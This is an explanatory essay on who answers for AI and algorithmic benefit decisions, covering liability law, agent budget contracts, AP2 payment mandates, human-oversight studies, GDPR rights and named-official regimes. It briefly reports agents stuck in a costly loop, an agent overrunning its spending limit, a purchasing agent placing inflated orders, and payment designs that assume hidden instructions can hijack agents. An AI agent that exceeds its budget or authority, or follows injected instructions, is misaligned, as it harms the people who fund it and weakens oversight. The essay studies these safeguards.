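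### What European and Californian law now provides

Directive 2024/2853 replaces the European Union's 1985 law on defective products and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the developer was careless.

Several of the directive's provisions help victims when software is opaque. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once the victim shows that it is likely. A developer can also be liable for a fault that appears after the sale, for example through an update or learning under the developer's control. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control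 takes on the maker's liability. The directive does not require developers to carry insurance, but it allows governments to set up compensation schemes for victims when the defendant is insolvent.

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It covered fault-based claims, which can be brought against deployers as well as developers. If a victim showed that a defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, a court could, under certain conditions, have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. Courts could also have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems. The proposal included a later review of whether some operators should be strictly liable and required to carry insurance. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so national law still governs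 these claims.

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Neither the housing department nor the company could therefore defend itself in a lawsuit by saying that the system decided.

The law does not create a new right to sue, and defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. To argue that the harm was unforeseeable, they can use Matthias's argument that makers cannot predict what a learning machine will do. Plaintiffs can reply that a known error rate makes errors foreseeable.

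### Do these rules reach a refused benefit or a high price?

The repair fund example assumed that the company was liable for all of the damage. In practice, these laws give most people who lose out in an allocation no claim, because they have lost only money.

Lawyers call this pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss that does not follow from an injury or from damage to the claimant's property. If a lorry hits a bridge, the driver must pay for the bridge, but usually owes nothing to the shops that lose customers while it is shut. Courts in England and the United States generally reject negligence claims for such losses, partly because one mistake could produce an unlimited number of them. French law is more open to such claims in principle.

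The new European directive compensates people for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. Its preamble states that pure economic loss and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability, so the directive does not cover the couple's refused grant. If their ceiling later collapses and injures one of them, the directive covers that kind of harm, but they still have to show that the scoring program was defective. The directive defines a defect as a lack of the safety that people are entitled to expect, and it is unclear whether people are entitled to expect a program that ranks applications to protect them from an unsafe ceiling. A disabled person who falls at home after a formula has cut her care would have a stronger case, but she too could use the directive only against the developer,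 unless the agency had substantially modified the program.

The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have left national law to determine which losses are recoverable. It might have helped someone who already had a claim, such as one for discrimination, but could not prove what the system had done, though it would not have let an applicant recover losses from a refused grant where national law did not allow it.

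People can sometimes recover purely financial losses. The Air Canada passenger succeeded because he had relied on a careless statement by the airline. Someone with a contract or a specific statutory right may also have a claim. Buyers who simply pay too much usually have no claim, since sellers have no general duty to charge a fair price and competition law generally requires an anticompetitive agreement.

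Public bodies have further protection. The US Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the federal government for many wrongs, but it excludes claims over officials' policy discretion and claims over an employee who takes due care in carrying out a statute or regulation, even if the regulation is invalid. A clerk who correctly applies an unlawful formula closely fits the second exclusion. In California, public bodies are immune from claims for damages unless a statute provides otherwise, so a law that removes one defence does little to help someone suing a city that is already immune.

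Courts have also refused damages because an appeal was available. In *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988), officials had wrongly stopped people's federal disability benefits and later restored them. The recipients sued over the hardship they suffered in between. The US Supreme Court declined to add a right to damages because Congress had already provided appeals and back payments. In *Rowley* (2007), the English Court of Appeal similarly held that the Child Support Agency owed no duty of care to a mother who said it had mishandled her children's maintenance.

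In Germany, section 839 of the Civil Code and the constitution can require the state to compensate people for financial losses when an official negligently breaches a duty owed to them. Claimants lose this right if they carelessly fail to use an available appeal, so an applicant who accepts an unexplained refusal may get nothing.

Immunity has a reasonable purpose, because a council that risked a lawsuit over every grant might spend its money on lawyers or stop giving grants. But an appeal that only restores the original payment or a court review without a penalty does little to deter mistakes. To deter them, a court or statute has to add interest, compensation or a penalty.

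Where damages are available, the budget they come from also matters. A firm's owners bear the cost of its mistakes and can replace its managers. When a city pays €10 million, the money comes from taxpayers, including the people the program wrongly refused, while the head of housing loses nothing personally. If the council takes the payment out of next year's repair fund, less money will be left for the next group of applicants.

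## Spending limits, records, human override and named officials

Damages come after the harm, and people who lose only money through an allocation decision can rarely claim them. Before any harm occurs, a principal can also limit what a program may spend, record what it has permission to do, give a person the power to reverse its decisions, or name the official who will answer for them.

### Budgets passed down a chain of agents

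In late 2025 a team set up four AI agents to do research together. Two of them got stuck in a loop and spent eleven days asking each other for clarification. Nobody had given them a budget or a stopping rule, and the team discovered the loop when a $47,000 bill arrived. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) uses this story to argue that software that hands tasks to other software needs a spending rule.

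Their contract states the inputs an agent receives, the output it must produce, the tools it may use, the resources it may consume, the time it has, the test of success, and the events that end the work. An agent that delegates parts of its task writes a contract for each helper, and the helpers' budgets cannot total more than its own.

Suppose the council gives a coordinating agent the €4 million repair fund. The agent holds back 10% as a reserve and gives three district agents €1.6 million, €1.2 million and €0.8 million. The third district agent may hire a specialist agent for roofs, but only out of its own €0.8 million. Together the agents cannot spend more than €4 million, however many join the chain. Any unspent money returns to the pool.

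Ye and Tan tested contracts on agents that wrote code and revised it until a reviewing agent approved. The contract limited the agents to three rounds and 50,000 tokens, compared with six rounds and unlimited tokens without it. Average use fell by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. A few runaway attempts probably account for much of the higher average, since its standard deviation was about 73,000. Agents with contracts solved 37 of the 70 problems, while agents without them solved 42. Chance could explain that gap, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss of quality.

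In another test, with 50 research topics, the coordinator never allocated more than its budget, but one agent used 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000 before the system stopped it. Suppliers report the number of tokens in a reply only once the reply is complete, so a contract can block the next step but not the one in progress. Payments are easier to control, because a bank knows the amount before it releases the money.

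A budget does not determine who receives the money, so a district agent can pay its whole €0.8 million to the wrong households and stay within its contract. The spending limit holds through every handover, but Darapaneni and colleagues' estimate of losses along a chain suggests that the council's intentions may be lost. The capped-delegation model showed that a limit also does nothing for people who receive too little.

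### One purchase and its record

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as a common way for agents to prove that they have permission to buy. In April 2026 Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on replacing passwords, and released a version that lets an agent pay while its user is away. PYMNTS reports that the alliance will draw on AP2 and a similar Mastercard framework to write a standard.

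A mandate in AP2 is a signed digital permission, which is much narrower than the mandate a council gives its housing department. An example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* concerns a pair of gold trainers:

1. The user asks a shopping agent for the shoes. The agent drafts a permission to buy one pair of this model in a women's size 9, from one named shop, for no more than $200, within an hour.
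2. A separate screen, which no language model may run, shows the user the draft. The user approves it, perhaps with a fingerprint, and leaves.
3. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs an offer of one pair for $199.
4. The agent signs one permission for the basket and another for the payment. Both contain a code computed from the shop's offer, so nobody can use them for a different basket.
5. The company that holds the card details checks the payment against the user's limits. The shop checks the basket against the user's conditions, and its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this basket.
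6. The shop and the processor send back signed receipts.

Ordinary code with fixed rules has to make all these checks. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably stop hidden instructions from hijacking an agent, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. A user can also cap total spending. In Darapaneni and colleagues' example, a purchasing agent placed forty inflated orders. Limits of $200 per purchase and $1,000 overall would have stopped it after five orders of $200 each, but the checks would not have revealed the inflated prices.

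In a dispute, the signatures show which limits somebody approved, what the shop offered and what the agent accepted. They are good evidence against a shop that changes its price afterwards or an agent that exceeds its limit. But AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not specify how to use the evidence to settle the dispute. It also does not cover cases where one agent passes its permission to another, which Ye and Tan's contracts address.

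The first step is the weakest because the agent itself writes the draft. If it misunderstood the request and the user approved the draft without reading it, the record shows no error even though the agent bought the wrong shoes. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready merchants are for shopping agents, also points out that a mandate doesn't show that the signed basket matched what the person asked for. In one version of AP2, the company that supplies the agent also provides the signature in step 2, so a user who denies having agreed must dispute a record that this company made.

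The record also does not prove that the shoes arrived. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) distinguishes proof that someone did a task, proof that the result met the agreed conditions, and proof of who is responsible for a failure. A public body would need all three. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists further evidence that an institution needs for each payment, such as the budget and the version of the policy in force, and finds no common standard for recording it. For the couple with the leaking roof, a perfect chain of signatures could prove that the program had authority to refuse anyone who scored below 64, but not that 61 was the right score for their roof.

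Someone must also be able to withdraw a permission. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether an agent may act inside a person's online account. If the platform decides, it can shut out useful agents to protect its own business, so people invest too little in them. If the user decides, an agent's supplier has too little reason to prevent harm to others. They favour requiring the platform to admit agents that users can revoke and outsiders can audit, while letting it refuse the rest. Their simulations use illustrative numbers, so they show how such a rule could help but not how much.

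### Can a human reviewer catch the mistakes?

Governments often promise that a person will check a program's decisions. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some prohibit decisions made without human involvement, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require that the human contribution be "meaningful". Green found little evidence that people can do what the policies require. They tend to follow bad advice and override good advice. He concluded that such policies make faulty algorithms look safe and let agencies and vendors pass the blame to front-line staff, creating the moral crumple zones Elish described.

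Later experiments mostly support him. In a study published in 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from a program. Those advised by a program that discriminated followed it as readily as others followed one designed to be fair.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between job candidates of different races with comparable CVs. People chose the groups at equal rates when they had no advice or neutral advice from an AI program. When the program favoured one group, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The participants were not hiring for a real employer, so they had less reason to resist its advice than a manager who must work with the person chosen.

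In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Most could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right than without it, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. A reviewer who is misled in this way is a poor safeguard against the errors she is there to catch.

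#### Time, information and authority

Poor job design may explain part of these reviewers' failure. The city's caseworker gets 200 files a day, which leaves her 2.4 minutes for each in an eight-hour day. In the same time she could study 24 files for 20 minutes each. Shaw and Nave found that people were better at rejecting faulty advice when they were paid for correct answers and given immediate feedback, and worse at it under a time limit, but they still followed some faulty advice in both cases.

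A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides better evidence for the reply. Staff there use a program that estimates risk to help them decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and the fault made some of its scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the program when its score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Unlike the participants in most experiments, the staff had professional experience and information that did not come from the program. Australia's aged-care assessors also had both when they lost their override.

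Overriding more decisions does not always reduce mistakes. Suppose the program refuses 970 people correctly and 30 wrongly. A reviewer reverses half of the wrong refusals but also 5% of the correct ones. That leaves 15 of the original errors and adds about 49 new ones, which favour applicants but use up more of the fund.

A city can test a reviewer by adding unmarked test files for which experts have already agreed on the answer. If the reviewer reverses only two of 20 planted errors, her signature offers little protection. Green also wants agencies, before they use an algorithm, to show evidence that their staff can oversee it and to submit that evidence for public review and democratic approval. This would shift the burden from the caseworker to the people who chose the system.

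### Rights to reasons and review

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Organisations may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

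In a dispute over SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, the Court of Justice of the European Union had to rule on who makes such a decision. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and the general method but kept the details secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise only the lender would count as having made a decision, and only the bureau could explain the score. The couple face the same split between the housing department and the software company. If the department relies heavily on a score that the company calculates from their personal data, they can use the ruling to argue that the company must answer too.

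In February 2025 the court described what an adequate explanation contains. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to learn, in terms she could understand, which of her data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how. A formula alone would not be enough, but an account of how different data would have changed the result might be. Such an account would help a member of the city's appeals panel who asks whether a winter survey would have changed the couple's score. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

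The word "solely" weakens Article 22, because an organisation can try to escape the article by adding a person who approves everything. Courts can reject this tactic, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did in 2023. Uber claimed that its staff had reviewed the automated fraud findings that led it to deactivate several drivers' accounts, but the court found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

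Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, override or stop them, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of the system's role in a decision. The oversight duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as benefit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

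Many of the systems that have done the most harm would not count as AI under the EU AI Act. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, as Robodebt did. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such exclusion, so it may offer more protection against a harsh formula than the AI Act does.

Colorado shows how insecure such rights can be. Its 2024 AI Act would have given people an explanation of an adverse decision, a chance to correct their data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. It would also have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature delayed the start date from February to June 2026, then replaced the law in May 2026 with Senate Bill 26-189, which starts in January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care but keeps rights to an explanation, correction and human review.

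All these rights depend on someone noticing a problem and having the energy to pursue it. Even a successful review may leave the rule unchanged, as happened with Robodebt.

### Officials with named duties

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers most financial firms.

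Regulators must approve each senior manager before she starts. A signed statement sets out what she is responsible for, and larger firms keep a map of how the responsibilities fit together. The regulators also publish a list of duties that a firm must assign to somebody. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulators can penalise her if she did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament intended to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but it dropped this requirement before the regime began, so the regulators have to prove that a manager did not.

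The reasonable-steps test avoids Matthias's worry about unpredictable machines, because a manager can test a machine, monitor it and prepare to switch it off without predicting its individual decisions. It also fits Davies's proposed law, since it depends on what the manager could have done.

The closest case to a faulty program bought from a supplier is that of the bank TSB. In April 2018 it moved its customers to a new computer system supplied by a sister company, and many lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, fined the former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that the supplier was ready. He had relied on its assurances without checking them enough. His fine came five years after the failure and was less than a five-hundredth of the bank's,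 but the fact that the supplier had built the system did not excuse him.

Such cases are rare. Jes Staley of Barclays, the best-known senior manager to face penalties, was penalised for his own conduct. Regulators fined him in 2018 for trying to unmask a whistleblower, and in 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban over misleading statements about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. The small number of fines could mean that managers now take care or that regulators seldom pursue them. About 95% of firms in a 2020 PRA survey said the regime had improved behaviour, but they were answering their own regulator, and there is no similar group of banks outside the regime to compare them with.

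It is also unclear what counts as reasonable steps when AI is involved. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain by the end of the year how much assurance about AI systems it expects from senior managers. A city that copied the regime would face the same question. The city could make the head of housing responsible for testing the program, publishing its error rate and suspending it when the rate gets too high. Without the budget and authority to do all three, she would be blamed for failures she had little control over, just as a more junior official would be.

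### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI assistant from the government's online services portal, as the minister for public procurement. He said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and free them of corruption. Reuters reported that the government gave no details of any human oversight.

Diella holds no office in the ordinary sense. The presidential decree made Prime Minister Rama responsible for creating and running it, so he is legally accountable for it. Public bodies still need officials to sign their purchase contracts. Parliament can question Rama but can get only generated text from Diella. A losing bidder who suspects unfair treatment would need to know who wrote the criteria, who entered the data and who could change the software, and Diella's title of minister does not identify any of these people.

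In December 2025 a court placed the director and deputy director of the National Agency for Information Society, which developed Diella, under house arrest while anti-corruption prosecutors investigated whether they had rigged tenders. The investigation concerns the officials' conduct, not Diella's decisions, and an arrest is not a finding of guilt. But a program cannot remove corruption from procurement if corrupt people can control it. In 2026 the actress who had lent Diella her face objected to its new role and sued the Albanian authorities, since there was no one else she could sue.

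Under the British regime, the regulator starts with a named person and asks what she did about the systems in her area. In Albania, the AI system itself holds the official title, so an outsider has to read the decree to learn which person is responsible.

### A proof that accountability is impossible?

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that above a certain level of autonomy no scheme that assigns responsibility to individuals can be legitimate. They consider humans and AI agents that influence one another in a loop. An agent's autonomy score is the share of its actions that go beyond what its supervisor would approve, multiplied by the share of its beliefs that the supervisor cannot infer. They set four conditions:

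1. Only those who helped to cause an outcome bear responsibility for it.
2. Nobody's share of responsibility exceeds the probability they could have given to the outcome when they acted.
3. At least one share is more than trivial.
4. The shares add up to 100%.

If the loop has n members and the lowest autonomy score among its AI agents is L, the model's assumptions imply that no member can foresee certain outcomes of the loop with a probability above 1 − L. By the second condition, the members' shares of responsibility then add up to at most n(1 − L). The fourth condition fails if this limit is below 1, that is, if L is greater than 1 − 1/n. In the paper's example of a trading firm, the smallest loop has three members and the lowest score is 0.621. The shares can add up to 3 × 0.379, or 1.137, so the firm passes this test. If the lowest score rises to 0.7, the shares can add up to only 0.9,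 and at least a tenth of the responsibility is assigned to no one. The theorem does not apply where people review an agent's output and the agent does not react to them within the same round of decisions.

The four conditions conflict mainly because of the second, which few real institutions would accept. Suppose a drunk driver has a 1% chance of hitting someone, and does. The second condition limits his responsibility to 1% and leaves the other 99% with nobody, even though the case involves neither AI nor a loop. The conditions can therefore conflict at any level of autonomy if the harm was unlikely. Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof that legitimate schemes exist below the threshold avoids this problem by assuming that the probabilities of everyone involved add up to at least 1. That assumption does not fit a city whose program wrongly refuses three people in a hundred.

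The formula also implies that larger loops are easier to govern. A loop of two fails above a score of 0.5, while a loop of ten can tolerate 0.9, because more members can take a share. In most organisations, however, spreading a decision over more people makes it harder to find one who will answer for it. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems, but they say this confirms only that the model is internally consistent.

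Real institutions seldom divide responsibility according to foresight. Employers answer for their employees, courts can hold each of several wrongdoers liable for the whole harm, and a senior manager answers for whether she took reasonable steps. The theorem therefore does not rule out a council naming an official to answer for its program. Its emphasis on loops is more useful, because when agents and staff react to each other within minutes, investigators will struggle to trace the cause of a loss. A city may therefore want to stop an agent from adjusting to its reviewers until a round of grants is over.

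### What each design supplies and how much it slows decisions

| Design | Part of accountability it supplies | What is still missing | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget contract | None directly; it limits the harm that someone must answer for | Reasons, a forum and consequences | Very little |
| Payment mandate | Evidence for a forum | The forum, and rules for settling a dispute | Seconds, or a wait for the user's approval |
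| Human override | A chance to correct a decision before it does harm | Consequences; reliable correction, unless someone tests the reviewer | Minutes for each case |
| Right to reasons and review | Reasons, questions and a forum | Usually a penalty, and any help for people who do not ask | Weeks or months for those who appeal |
| Named official | Someone to question and penalise | A remedy for the individual | Little for each case, but a slower launch |

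Human review is the only one of these measures that takes more work with every case. If the city receives 10,000 applications, studying each for 20 minutes takes about 3,300 hours, or roughly two full-time staff for a year. Studying only the 1,000 closest to the cutoff, where a small error is most likely to change the result, takes about 330 hours. But a typing error that records a collapsed ceiling as a cracked tile could put an applicant so far below the cutoff that the file would not be reviewed. Reviewing another 500 files drawn at random would take about 170 hours. This would catch only a few such mistakes, but it would give the head of housing an estimate of the program's error rate, which she needs to answer for it.
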